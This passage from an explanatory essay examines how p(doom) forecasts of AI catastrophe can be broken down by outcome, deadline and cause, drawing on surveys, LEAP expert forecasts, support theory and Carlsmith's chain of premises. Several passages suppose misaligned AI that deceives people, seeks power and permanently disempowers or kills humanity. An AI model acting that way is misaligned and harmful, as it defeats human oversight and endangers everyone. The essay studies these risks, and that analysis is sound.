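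These figures add to 100% only because the question forces a choice among the five worlds. Aaronson and Barak say the future could be a mixture of them, move from one to another or match none. A bloodless AI takeover that leaves people comfortable but powerless doesn't clearly fit any of the five. AI-Fizzle has also become less plausible since they wrote the post in 2023, because AI systems can now prove hard theorems, which they listed as a feature of Futurama.

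The statistician Nate Silver separates the size of AI's impact from how good that impact would be. In his 2024 book *On the Edge*, he rates inventions on a "Technological Richter Scale", on which each step up is ten times as disruptive and correspondingly rarer. Credit cards are a 7, electricity and the internet are 8s, and agriculture and the printing press are 9s. A 10 begins a new epoch, as AI would if it replaced humanity as the dominant force on Earth. Silver's chart plots impact against goodness and shows the probability of each combination as a number of small hexagons. A contributor to the forum thread *More fake AI podcasts about Beeminder* likes this layout without agreeing with Silver's probabilities.

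At level 10, Silver expects the result to be either very good or very bad, with even odds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, agrees that a middling result is unlikely at that level but thinks the odds of a good one are worse than even. He is much more hopeful about smaller impacts, and would give at least a 70% chance of an extraordinarily good result if AI stopped at level 8.

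The chart shows that a p(doom) of 10% can come from very different beliefs about technology. One person might think AI has a 20% chance of reaching level 10 and expect half of those futures to end in disaster. Another might be sure that AI will reach level 10 but think only a tenth of those futures end that way. If neither sees any risk of doom at lower levels, the first person's other 90% is mostly ordinary technological change, while the second person's is almost entirely utopia. Mowshowitz complains that most people who argue everything will be fine are really arguing that AI will never reach level 10, and he wishes they would say so.

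### Survival without flourishing

Even a future that most people would call good may fall far short of what was possible. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays published in 2025. They split the expected value of the future into two factors:

Expected value = P(survival) × average share of the possible value achieved, given survival

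Survival here means avoiding extinction and any other almost total loss of value. The series illustrates the formula with an 80% chance of survival and a future that achieves 10% of its potential value if humanity survives. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible whenever humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

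The argument depends on the second factor being low. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it probably is, because one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating vast numbers of digital minds or using the resources of space poorly, could waste most of the value of a rich, free and peaceful society. If value depends on several such things multiplied together, a civilisation has to do well on all of them. One that scored 60% on each of five would achieve only 0.6^5, or about 8%, of the possible value. They also doubt that people will naturally come to agree on the right values and act on them, though they think trade between people with different values could help.

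People who don't compare the future with an astronomical best case will be less worried. If a few billion people living long, happy lives is already most of what matters, a merely pleasant future achieves most of the possible value. This disagreement in population ethics also affects what counts as an existential catastrophe.

Two invented forecasters, Lena and Omar, share a p(doom) of 10%. Lena expects AI to turn out either very well or rather badly, while Omar expects a moderate improvement on today. Scale A suits someone who mainly wants people to have decent lives. Scale B measures each future against the best possible one.

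| Future | Lena | Omar | Value on scale A | Value on scale B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 30% | 0% | 20 | 1 |
| Middling | 10% | 80% | 80 | 5 |
| Excellent | 50% | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value on scale A | 64 | 74 | | |
| Expected value on scale B | 50.8 | 14 | | |

Each expected value is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its value. Lena's on scale A, for instance, is 30% × 20 + 10% × 80 + 50% × 100, or 64. Omar's forecast has the higher expected value on scale A, but Lena's is more than three times Omar's on scale B.

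The scale also affects what people should work on. Suppose Omar could either eliminate doom, with the probabilities of the other outcomes rising proportionally, or turn half of the middling futures into excellent ones. On scale A, each change would add about 8 points. On scale B, eliminating doom would add 1.6 points and improving the middling futures would add 38.

In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed terms for large improvements in the future's prospects. They borrowed J. R. R. Tolkien's word "eucatastrophe", a sudden turn for the better in a story, and defined an existential eucatastrophe as an event that leaves the expected value of the future much higher than before. "Existential hope" is the chance of such an event. For example, if people had only a 1% chance of escaping a world dictatorship and then overthrew it, the future's expected value would rise a hundredfold, which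 would be a clear eucatastrophe.

The probability of a eucatastrophe differs from the probability of a good future, because the future could improve gradually or already look good. The probability of a eucatastrophe also depends on the value scale. Omar's 14 on scale B could rise sevenfold, but his 74 on scale A could rise by only about a third, so hardly anything could count as a eucatastrophe on scale A.

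### Growth and welfare at the same p(doom)

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares good and bad scenarios that follow the arrival of AI able to do all economically valuable work. In the best one, "cornucopia", AI takes over decision-making but pursues goals that are good for people, and the economy grows in line with the number of computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner put historical growth in computing power at 20% to 30% a year. An economy growing at 25% a year would be about nine times as large after a decade, compared with 1.2 times at 2% a year.

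In the worse scenarios, AI's goals conflict with people's, and extinction comes either immediately after the takeover or later. A 10% risk of immediate extinction is worse for welfare than a 10% risk of extinction after a century of abundance, although both count equally towards a p(doom) without a deadline. Outcomes within the remaining 90% can differ just as much, depending on how fast the economy grows and who benefits.

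Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on whether there is a limit to how much wealth can improve lives. Suppose life today is worth 90 on a scale where extinction is zero and no amount of wealth can take anyone above 100. Then even limitless growth justifies at most a 10% risk, because a 90% chance of 100 is worth 90. If wealth could raise the value of life to 1,000, the planner would accept a risk of up to 91%.

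Growiec and Prettner consider the unlimited case unrealistic. In their main results, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if some risk remained. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion requires both a p(doom) and a view about how much better than today the good futures would be.

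### Can anyone measure a good future?

Good outcomes seem harder to define than bad ones, because people with very different values can agree on whether everyone is dead but not on whether a society is flourishing. Aaronson and Barak admit that people could disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked where they would put a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg, Aaronson replied that it depended on whether you think life as a cyborg is heaven, hell or neither.

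Cornucopia, a more serious example, is Growiec and Prettner's best case, even though they expect humans to lose control permanently in it. That fits the usual definition of permanent disempowerment, which some people count as doom.

One reply is that the milder kinds of doom are also hard to define, as disputes over disempowerment show. Another is that forecasters can use measurable stand-ins, such as life expectancy or economic growth. LEAP's experts did this in the panel's tenth wave, from June 16 to July 7, 2026. The table gives their median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The last row comes from the previous wave, when the institute asked about catastrophes. Cells are empty where the institute's summary gives no figure.

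| Measure | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Economic growth in advanced economies, 2050 | About 2% | | 5% |
| Economic growth in emerging and developing economies, 2050 | 4.4% | | Close to 6% |
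| AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 | | 2% | 10% |

Even in the rapid scenario, where AI at least matches the best humans by 2030, the median expert expects growth of only 5% in rich countries two decades later, and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. The 5% forecast is much closer to Futurama than to cornucopia. Some panellists think poorer countries will gain less because AI and robots could bring manufacturing, the usual route out of poverty, back to rich countries.

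The same trade can look good or bad depending on the stand-ins chosen. If a global catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, the four percentage points that rapid progress adds to the risk by 2050 amount to at least 32 million expected deaths. Preventing 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases would take 28 years to offset that.

Life expectancy gives a much more favourable result. By 2100, rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and ten years to US life expectancy. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of the population and each victim lost 40 years, the extra risk would shorten the average life by about four months. Even if it killed everyone, the reduction would be about three years, not counting people who would have been born later. These are rough comparisons of medians, and US life expectancy doesn't represent the world's.

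Some stand-ins for a good future barely respond to progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about life satisfaction, which people rate from 0 to 10. The world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI improves. Forecasters noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly moved the average either. They may be right that AI won't make people happier, but a flat average could also hide a real improvement. The top of the scale is the best life a person can imagine for themselves, so people who get used to better lives may raise their standards.

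Willingness to accept, the amount people would have to be paid to give up a product, has a similar weakness. The median expert expects US chatbot users to need $450 on average to go without AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. The 2030 figure comes to about $18,000 a year, close to the $17,530 that 2019 experiments found for search engines. The methods differ, but an AI able to do any job as well as the best humans is surely a bigger change than a search engine.

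Stand-ins such as life expectancy and economic growth work best for middling futures, in which countries still publish economic statistics and people still fill in surveys. They are much worse at separating a good future from a comfortable one in which humans have permanently lost control, since people could live long lives and economies could grow fast in both. Forecasters could add a question about control, such as whether elected governments can still shut down the most powerful AI systems. They would also need to estimate the probability of good results for health, wealth and control together, because separate medians for each don't provide it.

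## What is gained and lost by splitting the number

Splitting a p(doom) mainly helps readers tell whether two people disagree. Comparing two percentages means little unless each is tied to a specific event and deadline. Three pairs of figures from earlier sections show how much splitting can change the comparison.

### Three comparisons

Hubinger gave more than a 10% chance that AI kills every human by September 2036. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before the end of 2050. The different definitions can't explain this gap, because if AI had killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger must therefore give LEAP's event more than a 10% chance too. At least half of LEAP's experts gave it 2% or less, so they disagree with him.

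Disagreement about which deaths count as caused by AI can't explain the gap between the two figures, because the same experts gave only 4.2% to a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Hubinger might expect AI to improve faster than the experts do, but that wouldn't fully explain the gap either. When the institute asked the experts to assume rapid progress by 2030, their median rose only to 5%, so they must also disagree with him about how dangerous the resulting systems would be.

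The gap is also wider than the factor of five between 10% and 2%, because the 2% covers a longer period and includes less severe outcomes. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% by the end of 2030 and 2% by the end of 2050, and linear interpolation gives about 0.8% by September 2036. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' probability of AI extinction was 18% of their probability of AI catastrophe. If that share held for LEAP's experts, they would put Hubinger's event at about 0.14%, a seventieth of his figure. The factor of 70 is only a rough guess because the 18% comes from different people, but the gap is at least a factor of five.

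Two estimates are certain to conflict only when the narrower event has the higher probability. If the broader event does, both may reflect the same beliefs, as with the Delphi study's 21.5% for catastrophic harm and LEAP's 0.3% for a global catastrophe, which is a narrower event.

Nobody can rank Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25% in this way. Suppose Musk means extinction, while Amodei means anything from extinction to a lasting dictatorship and thinks a third of those futures end in extinction. Amodei's figure for extinction would then be about 8%, less than half of Musk's. If instead Musk's figure covers the wider range and Amodei's covers only extinction, Amodei is more worried. Musk's remarks do little to clarify which he means. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said in July 2025 that AI would "most likely" be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see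 it. Even if the definitions matched, the five-point gap is smaller than the amount Christiano said his own answers might change from one day to the next.

The AI safety leaders' median of 25% is higher than the AI researchers' 5%, but this doesn't prove that the groups disagree. Both groups estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the leaders gave the higher number despite having the earlier deadline. However, the leaders' question covered a broader range of causes and outcomes. It didn't mention AI, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from dangers such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. It also didn't require the disempowerment to be as severe as extinction.

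Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how much the cause matters. His one in 10 for AI is 60% of his one in six for all existential risks. Applying that share to the leaders' 25% gives 15% for AI, still three times the researchers' median. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered, as the previous comparison of these surveys suggested, but the groups overlap. A quarter of the leaders gave 14% or less, and 41% of the researchers whose question had the 100-year limit gave at least 10%.

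### How Amodei's figure changed in retelling

At a conference in September 2025, Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked Amodei for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei replied. He then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Windows Central, a technology news site, restated the 25% as a chance of AI "dooming us all", although the number appeared alongside job losses in the article's web address. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute cited the Axios article as the source of a forecast of human extinction.

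| Version | What the 25% is for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's own words | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Axios' explanation of p(doom) | AI "destroys humanity" | None |
| Windows Central, web address | Job losses | None |
| Windows Central, text | AI "dooming us all" | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | "Human extinction" | "Next few decades" |

The outcome changed because readers applied Axios's definition of p(doom), the destruction of humanity, to Amodei's answer. He had been asked about p(doom), but he had just rejected the term and chosen different words. The deadline is harder to explain, because the Axios article doesn't contain one.

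The institute contrasted Amodei's 25% with LEAP's 2% by 2050 to show that forecasts "vary wildly". A 25% chance of extinction within a few decades would contradict the panel, which gave only 5% to a much smaller catastrophe by 2100. But Amodei's own words, a 25% chance of things going really badly, may be compatible with LEAP's forecast. Someone could mean a 2% chance of mass death and a 23% chance of dictatorship, economic ruin or a bloodless loss of control. It isn't known whether Amodei thinks anything like this, so his figure isn't good evidence that he disagrees with LEAP.

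Amodei's 75% also became a weaker claim when Windows Central interpreted it as the chance that AI won't doom everyone, which includes many mediocre futures that nobody would describe as going "really, really well". Taken literally, his two numbers add to 100% and leave no probability for those futures. He was probably giving a quick two-way answer on stage and may have counted some of them as going "badly", which makes it even less clear what "badly" covers.

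Speakers can make such mistakes more likely. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger's post began "Jacob is correct here". That endorsed Coxon's statement about the end of the decade, and Hubinger then gave his own percentage for the next decade. A reader who merged the two deadlines was careless, but the post made them easier to confuse.

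### The case for splitting

Critics of p(doom) usually object to vague statements only when they sound exact. One LessWrong contributor argued in 2026 that people who hear "I'm worried about AI risk" know they have learned little about the speaker's views, whereas people who hear "40%" may think they have learned a great deal and can argue for an hour without noticing that they mean different events.

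Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, adds that each meaning of the number leads to a different argument. If it is the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, much of the dispute will be about how fast AI improves. If it is the chance that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds superintelligence, the arrival date doesn't matter and the dispute is about whether people could control it. Someone who thinks current language models are a dead end, but that a truly general AI would be very hard to align, might give 1% by 2030 and 50% by 2100. They would sound like a sceptic or an alarmist depending on which number they mentioned.

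Nathan Barnard points out that different outcomes call for different precautions, which is another reason to split the number. Two people may both have a p(doom) of 20%, but one may fear a deceptive AI that kills everyone, while the other fears that humans will slowly lose influence. Better ways to detect deception might help with the first person's fear. The second person might care more about who owns AI companies and whether governments still depend on their citizens.

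The survey of AI safety leaders provides some evidence that people set priorities by outcome. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted their community to devote more resources to the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, but those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards spending less. The question didn't specify whether the total budget was fixed, so some people may have answered "more" to everything. Even so, nobody could have worked out from an overall risk of 25% how this group wanted to divide its resources.

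A single number can also hide what the speaker expects people to do. The LessWrong contributor has met people with a low p(doom) who think that racing to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but that humanity isn't foolish enough to do it. Suppose one of them gives a 60% chance of doom if developers race and 5% if they slow down, and thinks they will slow down with 90% probability:

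10% × 60% + 90% × 5% = 10.5%

Somebody else might put the risk at 10.5% whatever developers do, whereas the first person thinks racing makes it twelve times as high. If the first person publishes only the total, readers may take it as a reason to relax, which could make the slowdown less likely.

One commenter replied that no individual can change the overall probability by more than a tiny amount, so an unconditional figure is fine. That is true of most individuals, but the heads of governments and AI companies also give and hear these numbers, and their decisions can change the probability a lot.

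When people average several forecasts, it matters whether each number reflects only the forecaster's own analysis or has been adjusted towards other people's views. The contributor compares this to guessing how many beans are in a jar. One person writes 1,000. An expert would have written 5,000 but sees the first answer and compromises on 3,000. The independent guesses would have averaged 3,000, but the written ones average 2,000 because the first guess counts twice. Similar double counting happens when a survey includes both forecasters who adjusted their p(doom) towards other people's and the people they adjusted towards. Separate numbers for a person's own analysis and their final view would prevent this.

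Splitting an estimate doesn't show why the speaker believes it. The contributor imagines a gloomy man who started with odds of 99 to 1 on extinction and now gives 9 to 1 because he has read about a promising safety technique. His p(doom) is still as high as 90%, but the evidence was strong enough to cut his odds by a factor of 11. Dividing his 90% among five outcomes wouldn't reveal that either, so someone would have to ask him what changed his mind.

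### The defence of one rough number

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, asks nearly every guest for a p(doom). He agrees that choosing between 30% and 70% would be a waste of time if everybody accepted that the risk was between 10% and 90%, but more than a third of his guests don't. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Shapira thinks those answers explained most of their disagreement about policy. He estimates that the question yields only about one bit of information, as much as a single yes-or-no answer, but considers that a good place to start.

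*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends a similar test for people who build AI at leading companies. An answer below 1% suggests the person may not know the main arguments. Someone who answers 80% already accepts them, so the conversation can move on to what people in that job should do. According to the post, the number isn't useful in a conversation between two people who know the basics.

Words often convey how large someone thinks the risk is less clearly than a number would. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, has said that he is optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" (quoted in Axios). He might have meant 3% or 50%. One LessWrong user has noticed that some AI safety researchers seem cheerful until someone asks them for a number, and then say they expect most people to die.

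Shapira is right that 0.1% and 50% differ too much for rounding or mood to explain, but a difference in definition might explain the gap. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave 0.12% to an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 30% to a wider set of AI disasters over 1,000 years. The same people could therefore have landed on either side of the divide, depending on which question a podcast host asked. The defence of a rough number is much weaker for published lists of p(doom) figures than for conversations, because readers can't ask what each person meant, as a host can.

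Others say that speakers should simply define the term as they use it. One commenter gives the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence, then adds that many more complicated bad outcomes are also likely. This is sensible and takes only a sentence, but it accepts most of the case for splitting the number. The commenter has specified an outcome, a deadline and a condition, and has warned that the number leaves out other kinds of doom.

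A better objection is that the outcomes may almost always occur together. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of AI takeover and believes that 95% of takeovers would quickly kill everyone. Their probability of extinction from takeover is 19%, so a listener who confused the two figures would be off by only one percentage point. If they also expect any takeover to come soon after powerful AI arrives, their probability of doom within a few years of its arrival will be close to their probability of doom at any time. Many people who worried about AI in the early years expected roughly this sequence, which may be why they felt little need for separate terms.

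Fewer people seem to expect it now. One commenter on the survey of AI safety leaders puts takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly accepts Greenblatt's guesses about what would follow, a 25% chance of extinction and the death of about half of humanity on average. Multiplying gives:

- a probability of extinction of 35% × 25%, or about 9%
- an expected loss of 35% × 50%, or about 18%, of the people alive

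The takeover falls within ten years, but Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years later, so his 9% for extinction isn't a ten-year figure. Confusing takeover with extinction would overstate his extinction estimate by a factor of four. Listeners can't tell whether someone expects the two outcomes to coincide unless that person gives both numbers at least once.

Precise questions can also make conversations less pleasant and more useful. A participant in the 2022 tournament found it frustrating to argue about a carefully defined p(doom), but learned from it that the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century, which a looser question might never have revealed.

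### False precision

Robins (2025) set out the assumptions behind his estimate in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, published in June. He didn't claim to have found the right answer, and hoped mainly that a detailed argument would help people think clearly. By August 2026, when he published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), his estimate was five or six times as high. The exact increase is unclear because the later article gives the earlier one's title as "My P(doom) is 3.38%". The decimals can show readers how a calculation came out, but they give no useful information about the risk.

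A set of numbers can seem more precise than it is, even without decimals. Christiano's seven percentages fit together so neatly that a reader could easily think he had measured each one, although he claimed only half a significant figure. Coarser rounding helps, but the rounded parts may not add up to the rounded total. If a forecaster may use only 1%, 3%, 10% or 30%, Christiano's 11% for takeovers with mass death and 11% for other takeovers both become 10%, while their 22% total becomes 30%. Giving one significant figure and a plausible range is a reasonable compromise.

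A more basic complaint is that nobody can check the numbers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a merchant who used London's parish records in 1662 to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. Splitting p(doom) doesn't provide such records for extinction, but it produces some questions that will soon have answers, such as whether an AI-driven event will have killed 50 people or done $100 billion in damage by the end of 2031. A forecaster who does well on such questions deserves somewhat more trust, though accidents on that scale may have little in common with the death of 800 million people.

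Exact definitions can narrow the set of scenarios too much, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith mentions in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Under the 2022 tournament's cutoff, for example, a disaster that left 6,000 survivors would not count as extinction, though few people would consider it much better.

### Support theory

Describing a danger in more detail can make it seem more likely, even when the details add no information. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning how strongly the evidence that comes to mind favours it. If s stands for support, the judged probability of doom is:

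P(doom) = s(doom) ÷ [s(doom) + s(no doom)]

Replacing "doom" with a list of specific disasters usually increases its total support, because the list reminds people of possibilities or makes them more vivid. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. Suppose doom has a support of 1 and its absence has a support of 4, so the probability of doom is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If listing extinction, takeover and dystopia raises the support for doom to 1.5, the probability becomes 1.5 ÷ 5.5, or 27%. If the forecaster unpacks only the good futures instead, raising their support to 6, the probability of doom drops to 1 ÷ 7, or 14%. Unpacking both sides gives 1.5 ÷ 7.5, which is 20% again. The two effects won't usually cancel exactly, but listing many ways for AI to go wrong and only one way for it to go right risks inflating the estimate.

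*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on doctors. Fifty-nine doctors at Stanford read the same short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which added appendicitis and two other conditions. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and they put gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% in the short-list group.

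Another of their experiments is closer to splitting a forecast by deadline. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each doctor for the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. One of these must happen, so the averages should add to 100%, but they added to 164%. Separate groups of medical students estimated the chance that he would survive the hospital stay or the chance that he would die during it, and their averages were 78% and 21%, which add to 99%. The inflation therefore came from splitting the future into more than two parts.

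In the heart attack study, every group's estimate was higher than the frequency in the medical literature, so the extra probability was a mistake. The case of the woman with abdominal pain is less clear, because a doctor who had forgotten appendicitis should change the estimate on seeing it in a list. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to test whether a longer list corrects an oversight, makes the danger more vivid, or does both.

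The effect can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students about a woman with a fever and headache and added that many diagnoses were possible. 20% of the students recommended a brain scan when the researchers named only sinusitis, compared with 32% when they also named four other, more serious conditions. A long list of AI disasters might raise support for safety rules in the same way, without any new evidence.

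Support theory could also explain why AI Impacts got a mean of 9% for an extremely bad outcome when it listed four alternatives, but 16.2% when it asked about extinction or disempowerment alone. The wording differed too, so the survey doesn't prove this explanation.

Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple way to remove the effect. They suggest unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For AI, that means a forecaster who separates extinction from dystopia should also separate excellent futures from mediocre ones, and give all the probabilities together so that they must add up to 100%.

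### Multiplying premises

Splitting the *causes* of doom into steps can push the total in the other direction. Carlsmith's 2021 report estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities. People become able to build capable AI agents that make plans (65%) and have strong incentives to do so (80%). Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40%). Some of the misaligned agents seek power and do enormous damage (65%), they permanently disempower nearly everyone (40%), and this is an existential catastrophe (95%). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

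0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 5%

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10%. Increasing each of the first five probabilities by about 15%, for example from 40% to 46%, would double the product. Few people could defend 40% over 46% for any of these steps, so the total is much less certain than the calculation makes it look.

Carlsmith discusses the worry that long chains of premises produce biased totals. One reason is that people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises turned out to be true. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both cases, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying gives 0.5³, or 12.5%. But the failure of the first safeguard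 is strong evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the second and third much more likely to fail. The correct answer is:

50% × 0.9³ + 50% × 0.1³ = 36.5%

The mistake cuts the risk by about two-thirds, although the forecaster made no error about any single safeguard.

People may also hesitate to give very high probabilities. If six steps each deserve 95%, their product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% gets 26%. Adding more steps would lower the total further. The reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who multiplied five probabilities to get 2.6%, could have made either mistake, though the number of steps alone doesn't prove it.

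A detailed list of outcomes tends to raise the total, and a long chain of steps tends to lower it. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. A forecaster can estimate the total both directly and from its parts, then look for the cause of any large difference. Carlsmith still prefers explicit numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because they make it easier to see where people disagree. He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative.

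### Choosing the mildest figure

Splitting the estimate also lets speakers choose which number to quote. Vladimir Nesov warns that people can defend a low p(doom) by counting only extinction. His example is Ben Mann of Anthropic, who put his "x-risk" at 0% to 10% in an interview. Nesov would consider that unusually optimistic if Mann meant Bostrom's existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, but a much more ordinary view if he meant extinction. AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer the lower number, and campaigners have a reason to prefer the higher one.

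Going back to one number doesn't solve this problem, because people can still choose its definition in private. Publishing the whole breakdown at least lets others see which figures the speaker left out of a headline. Speakers can further reduce the temptation by deciding in advance which figure to use as a summary and defining it every time they use it.

Splitting a doom estimate into several numbers probably won't persuade people who reject the single number. King points out that many people find explicit probabilities strange, and that campaigners raised concern about climate change and nuclear war without centring public debate on such numbers. For a general audience, he recommends plain language such as "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". A detailed breakdown for that audience belongs in a linked document, for anyone who wants to compare forecasts.

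### A short reporting form

The form below lists the information a reader needs to compare forecasts. The last column gives the entries for LEAP's median expert, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute and its AIRO launch post.

| Item | What to give | LEAP's median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who, when, and whether the figure includes other people's views | Median of the experts' answers, May 19 to June 10, 2026 |
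| Outcome | The mildest event that would count | Within five years, deaths exceed a tenth of the starting world population |
| Cause | Which routes count | AI directly causes the catastrophe |
| Deadline | A calendar date | End of 2050 |
| Assumptions | Any conditions on technology or policy | None |
| Probability | One significant figure, with a range if possible | 2% |
| Effect of other assumptions | The same event under different conditions | 1% with slow AI progress, 5% with rapid progress |
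| A broader outcome | At least one, with the same deadline | 4.2% for a catastrophe of this size from any cause |
| A narrower outcome | Extinction, unless the main figure already covers it | Not given |
| Everything else | How the remaining probability divides between good, middling and bad futures | Not given |

A calendar date keeps a forecast's deadline from moving as time passes, and including broader and narrower outcomes lets readers check for some conflicts like the one between Hubinger and LEAP. The last line makes forecasters break down the good futures as well as the bad ones. The empty cell in that line matters because LEAP's other 98% includes bloodless takeovers and disasters that kill 500 million people, as well as every good future.

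Most people will quote only one sentence, so the forecaster should write that sentence too. For LEAP, that sentence could read, "In mid-2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by the end of 2050, or 5% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030."
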